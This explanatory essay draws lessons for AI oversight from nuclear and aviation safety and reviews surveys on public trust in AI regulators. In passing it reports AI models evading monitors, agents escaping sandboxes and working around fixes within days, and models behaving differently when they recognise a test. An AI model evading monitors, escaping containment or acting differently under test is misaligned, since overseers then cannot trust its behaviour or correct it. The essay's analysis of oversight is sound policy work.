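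INPO's critics object mainly to its secrecy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. INPO's defenders say that staff would be less candid if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They may be right, but the secrecy prevents INPO from assuring the public that a plant is safe, even when it has made the plant safer.

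Two layers of inspection did not always work either. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the damage grew. The NRC had also let the owner run the reactor about six weeks past the date its staff first proposed for a safety shutdown. The agency's inspector general later found that the cost to the owner had influenced that decision, even though the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power.

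### What carries over to AI

Commercial aviation is so safe and so well recorded that a bad design shows up quickly in the figures. Suppose airliners typically have one fatal crash in 3 million flights, and a new type has made 300,000 flights. If the new type is as safe as the others, the expected number of fatal crashes is 0.1, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 200. Regulators can ground the type on that evidence alone, but only after people have died. AI regulators could build similar records for control incidents, for instance by counting unauthorised actions per million agent tasks, but they have no record of irreversible losses of control to compare with.

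This difference is smaller in two of the four cases. BSE was a new disease with a long delay before any human victim appeared, and the reactors of the late 1960s were far larger than any that had run before. In both cases, officials relied on a comparison with something familiar (sheep with scrapie, or reactors a fifth of the size) and kept relying on it after contrary evidence appeared. Developers extrapolate in the same way when they use tests of weaker models to infer that a new one is safe. Such inferences are not necessarily wrong, since most of the large reactors ran without serious accidents, but the history suggests that anyone who makes one should say so and name the finding that would make them abandon it.

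A harder difference to overcome is that an AI model can change its behaviour when it recognises a test. The people who maintain a steel pipe may behave better when an inspector is watching, but the pipe doesn't. Inspection methods from these industries therefore work best on an AI company's networks, logs, alarms and staff, which resemble those of a power station.

AI also changes too quickly for the nuclear industry's inspection schedule. INPO inspected each plant roughly every two years, and the reactor was usually the same one as before. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra within about three months, and the new model was considerably better at evading monitors. Inspections two years apart could still examine whether the company investigates alarms, but their findings about any particular model would be out of date for most of that time.

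Peer inspection would need the most adaptation. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would win customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and fear that even independent evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. They could probably still share warnings about sandbox escapes, and inspectors could check containment without seeing training methods. The White House Accord already has its signatories meet to agree on standards. But INPO got its force from a regulator able to close a plant and a bill that every company would have to share, and the Accord has no equivalent of either.

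Congress could make each of the accord's six companies liable for up to \$10 billion for a disaster at any of them, which would give each a direct financial interest in how well the other five contained their agents. A careful company's security would then depend less on its rivals' goodwill. But the payments would still be small beside a \$20 trillion catastrophe, and the six might keep out newcomers whose mistakes they would have to pay for.

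The lessons about institutions apply best to AI, because they concern people's incentives more than the technology. A body that wants an industry to grow will tend to read uncertain evidence favorably, whether it concerns a reactor in Michigan or a new AI model. A company will be tempted to keep a bad test result to itself if no rule requires disclosure. Brundage and colleagues are surely right that near misses often give warning of worse to come, if somebody reports them.

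Radiation experts also changed their vocabulary to reflect uncertainty. In 1934 an American committee set a "tolerance dose", below which exposure was supposed to be generally harmless. By the 1940s, genetic experiments had cast doubt on any such threshold. The committee replaced the term with "maximum permissible dose", Walker writes, because it better conveyed that no amount of radiation was certifiably safe. An official using the new term could tell workers that somebody had decided to permit a dose, but could no longer call it harmless.

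## Whom does the public believe?

A statement about risk is of little use if people don't believe whoever makes it. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, Americans trusted independent experts on AI far more than they trusted governments or AI companies. But pollsters mostly asked who should regulate AI or judge a model's safety. They hardly ever asked whom people would believe about whether AI will stay under control, so the surveys are only a rough guide to that.

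### Experts first, companies usually last

In the largest survey, YouGov questioned almost 52,000 people for Anthropic (2026) in late 2025, and they trusted AI companies least of the institutions listed. Anthropic is an interested party and chose the questions, but it had no obvious reason to invent that result. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, covers October 2026, after the summer's breaches. Independent experts again came first. A federal agency, which doesn't exist yet and so has no record to hold against it, came second.

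Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked people to choose between the US government and Anthropic while the two were in dispute over a new model. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about government and companies separately, and its results put them in the opposite order:

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI's development and use | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
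| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Which three bodies they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Whom they trust more "to determine whether the model is safe" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
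| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How much confidence they have in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | Little or none: government 67%, companies 59% |

Pew's result doesn't really contradict the others, because its two questions concern different jobs. Someone could expect companies to behave fairly well and still doubt that Congress will pass a competent law. Pew's term "US companies" also includes the many firms that use AI but don't develop it.

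Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic, but only 44% chose between them, with 30% choosing the government and 14% Anthropic. More people (64%) took a side on a general question about disputes over AI safety, with 49% giving the government the final say and 15% the companies. Among those who took a side, the government led 68% to 32% on the first question and 77% to 23% on the second. Some people may think that the government should decide without thinking that it is the better judge, a view roughly in line with the argument from democratic legitimacy.

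The high scores for independent experts also call for some caution. Surveys that ask about "independent experts" without naming any let each respondent imagine experts they already like. METR and Apollo Research might score lower if they were named. Experts and governments also overlap, since the scientists at AISI are experts who work for a government.

### Wanting rules without trusting the rule-maker

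Support for regulation is much higher than trust in any regulator. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government to have a role in AI's development and regulation, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a similar gap in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

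Other polls after July had similar results. Two-thirds of Navigator's respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, including 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, people tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves and wanted companies and government to share the job.

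Requirements for outside checks are even more popular. In June, 89% of Verasight's respondents supported compulsory review of the most powerful systems by independent evaluators, and 81% would let the federal government block a release if it found a risk. These questions mention no drawbacks, which makes them easy to agree with. The EU's Eurobarometer survey did mention one, in the statement that AI should be carefully regulated for safety "even if this means that AI developers face some constraints" (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, 2026). Across the EU, 80% agreed, while 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. But few respondents are AI developers, so most would not face those constraints themselves.

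People outside the West also want rules for AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, of whom 70% thought AI needed regulation.

To accept a government's assurance, people would have to trust its information, which is different from supporting its rules. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies.

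### Party, country and wording

Polls that measure trust in a regulator partly measure people's opinion of whoever is in power. According to Pew, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% between August 2024 and February 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among Democrats, it rose by 20 points to 74%. A change of president would therefore lead some Americans to stop believing the government's assurances and others to start, even if the evidence stayed the same.

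The pattern also appears outside the United States. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, from a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that in most of them, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI effectively. The overall share who did ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, with a median of 55%.

People judge foreign regulators in much the same way. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports median trust of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who didn't, though probably few in either group had studied the AI Act. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%), but only 13% trusted China. Such low trust in China would be a problem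 for any global pact whose assurances depended on Chinese inspectors.

A question's wording can affect the result more than a year of news does. In that 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI. When Pew asked instead about confidence in "the U.S. government", 29% had at least some in August 2024 and 25% did in February 2026. The 2025 survey took place between these two, so a change of opinion probably doesn't explain its much higher figure. People may think better of their country than of its government, and the answer options also differed. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 36% had some or a great deal of confidence in January, but it covered only registered voters.

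Verasight asked a random half of its sample about a proposal by "a Senator" that AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, and told the other half that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. Belief in an assurance that AI is under control might also vary by party, depending on which politician gives it.

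### O'Neill on trusting the right people

The philosopher Onora O'Neill would object to most of these questions. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and in later talks and papers, she argues that people should try to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, judging them on particular tasks, rather than aim for more trust overall. Trusting a swindler does harm, and so does disbelieving an honest doctor. O'Neill gives the example of a schoolteacher whom she would trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. A question about trust in "AI companies" doesn't specify what the companies would be trusted to do.

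On O'Neill's account, people are trustworthy in a given matter if they are honest, competent and reliable in it. A speaker who wants to be believed should therefore give listeners evidence of these qualities that they can use. Publishing more may not help, because material that people can't assess doesn't help them judge the speaker. A system card that only specialists can interpret may be useful to them, but it gives everyone else very little usable evidence. O'Neill also thinks that deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

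People's confidence in their own expertise is a poor guide to how well they can judge. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, people who scored low on knowledge of AI were more likely than high scorers to rely on AI companies for guidance about its development. People who called themselves experts, used AI often or worked in technology held views closer to those of the low scorers.

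Reliability is the easiest quality to check for someone who will never read the technical report. Anyone can compare a dated promise with what happened, as Mowshowitz did with Altman's pledge on outside evaluators.

One sign of honesty is a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests, such as Anthropic's disclosure of break-ins that two of the victims hadn't noticed. Speakers also deserve some credit for saying what a test left out, or for correcting an earlier claim before anyone else points out the error. But honest people can be wrong, like the ministers who said British beef was safe.

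Competence is the hardest quality for a lay person to judge, and they mostly have to do it indirectly. They can ask whether the checker saw the models that the company uses internally, whether specialists who work for a competitor or outside the industry agree with the checker, and whether the checker's forecasts have come true. AISI's wrong prediction about its hardest cybersecurity test counts against its forecasting, but its decision to publish the failure counts in favour of its honesty.

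Speakers can learn to imitate most of these signs. Anyone can add a caveat, and declaring an interest may even do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about \$16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about \$20 if their interest stayed secret and about \$24 if the guesser knew of it, perhaps because they felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. They guessed about \$14 with honest advisers, \$17 with secretly biased ones and \$18 with openly biased ones. An executive's claims about AI shouldn't be trusted more because the executive first admits that the company sells it.

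### Do certificates and admissions change minds?

People say they want independent checks. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms such as monitoring and independent verification were in place. Experimental results are more mixed. In a survey of 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit significantly raised people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found no general effect of seals on trust. Trust rose only among people who already trusted the institution that issued the seal.

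If the second result holds more widely, a certificate mainly reassures people who already trust its issuer. An American government certificate would then do little to reassure the two-thirds of American adults who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. The first result is worrying because it suggests that a label can raise trust even when the audit behind it was poor. Gujarat's old auditing system would have given such a label to many plants that broke the pollution limit.

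Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. This suggests that AISI would lose less trust by describing a risk as "between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50" than as "highly uncertain", provided it had grounds for the numbers.

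Openness can also leave people less supportive of a technology, even as it increases their trust. John Kerr and colleagues, in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), gave people in Britain either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that included risks and gaps in the evidence. Readers found the balanced message more trustworthy, but the persuasive one left them more in favour of nuclear power. In a study of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that frankness about the drawbacks of a COVID-19 vaccine made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. A government that measures success by how readily people adopt AI, as Britain's did when it relaunched AISI, will be tempted to choose persuasive messages over balanced ones.

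These experiments measured reactions to one message over a few minutes. They can't show how people would respond to years of assurances about AI, or to the first assurance that proved false.

### Letting the public examine the evidence

Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, thinks the public should take part in judging AI systems, not only listen to others' assurances. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*, he told a panel at Harvard that if society lets only 20 organisations evaluate models, it will probably lose "really interesting insights". He would let anyone submit bug reports and take part in assessments. He suggested that the government might free a company from liability for a reported problem if the company fixes it within 60 days.

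Hugging Face noticed the summer's attack before OpenAI did, which gives his view some support, though he declined to discuss the attack. Owners of other servers could also report strange traffic without knowing how a model works. But most of the public sees only released products, and the prototype behind the attack was never released.

Sorting the reports would be a large job. Suppose that 100,000 arrive in a month and 100 of them describe something serious. A filter that catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly passes 5% of the others would send investigators 90 real problems and 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the reports they read would be serious. AI makes this worse because plausible reports become easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program, ended their paid bug-reporting scheme in early 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them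 written with AI. A good report can also be dangerous if it explains how to get past a safeguard, because others could follow it until the company fixes the flaw.

The offer on liability needs the most work. Someone would have to decide whether a problem was fixed, and OpenAI's agents got around the repairs it made in early July within days. If the relief covered harm done during the 60 days, the victims would bear the losses. A deadline for repairs would be no use after an irreversible loss of control.

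Another way to involve the public is to give a few people enough time to understand the evidence. Since 2010, Oregon has held panels of about two dozen voters, chosen at random to reflect the state's population. Each panel spends several days questioning experts and campaigners about a ballot measure, then writes a page about it for the pamphlet that goes to all voters. John Gastil and colleagues found that voters who read the page knew more about the measure, and that those who read the page on a prison-sentence measure also became much less likely to support that measure.

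A similar panel on AI could ask METR and Anthropic why a passage was missing from a report, and notice if the answer was evasive. To do this well, its members might need to see some of the redacted material, which Anthropic has been reluctant to show even to professionals. The panel could also say whether a 1 in 100 chance of an unauthorised change was acceptable, but it couldn't tell whether a model was hiding its aims.
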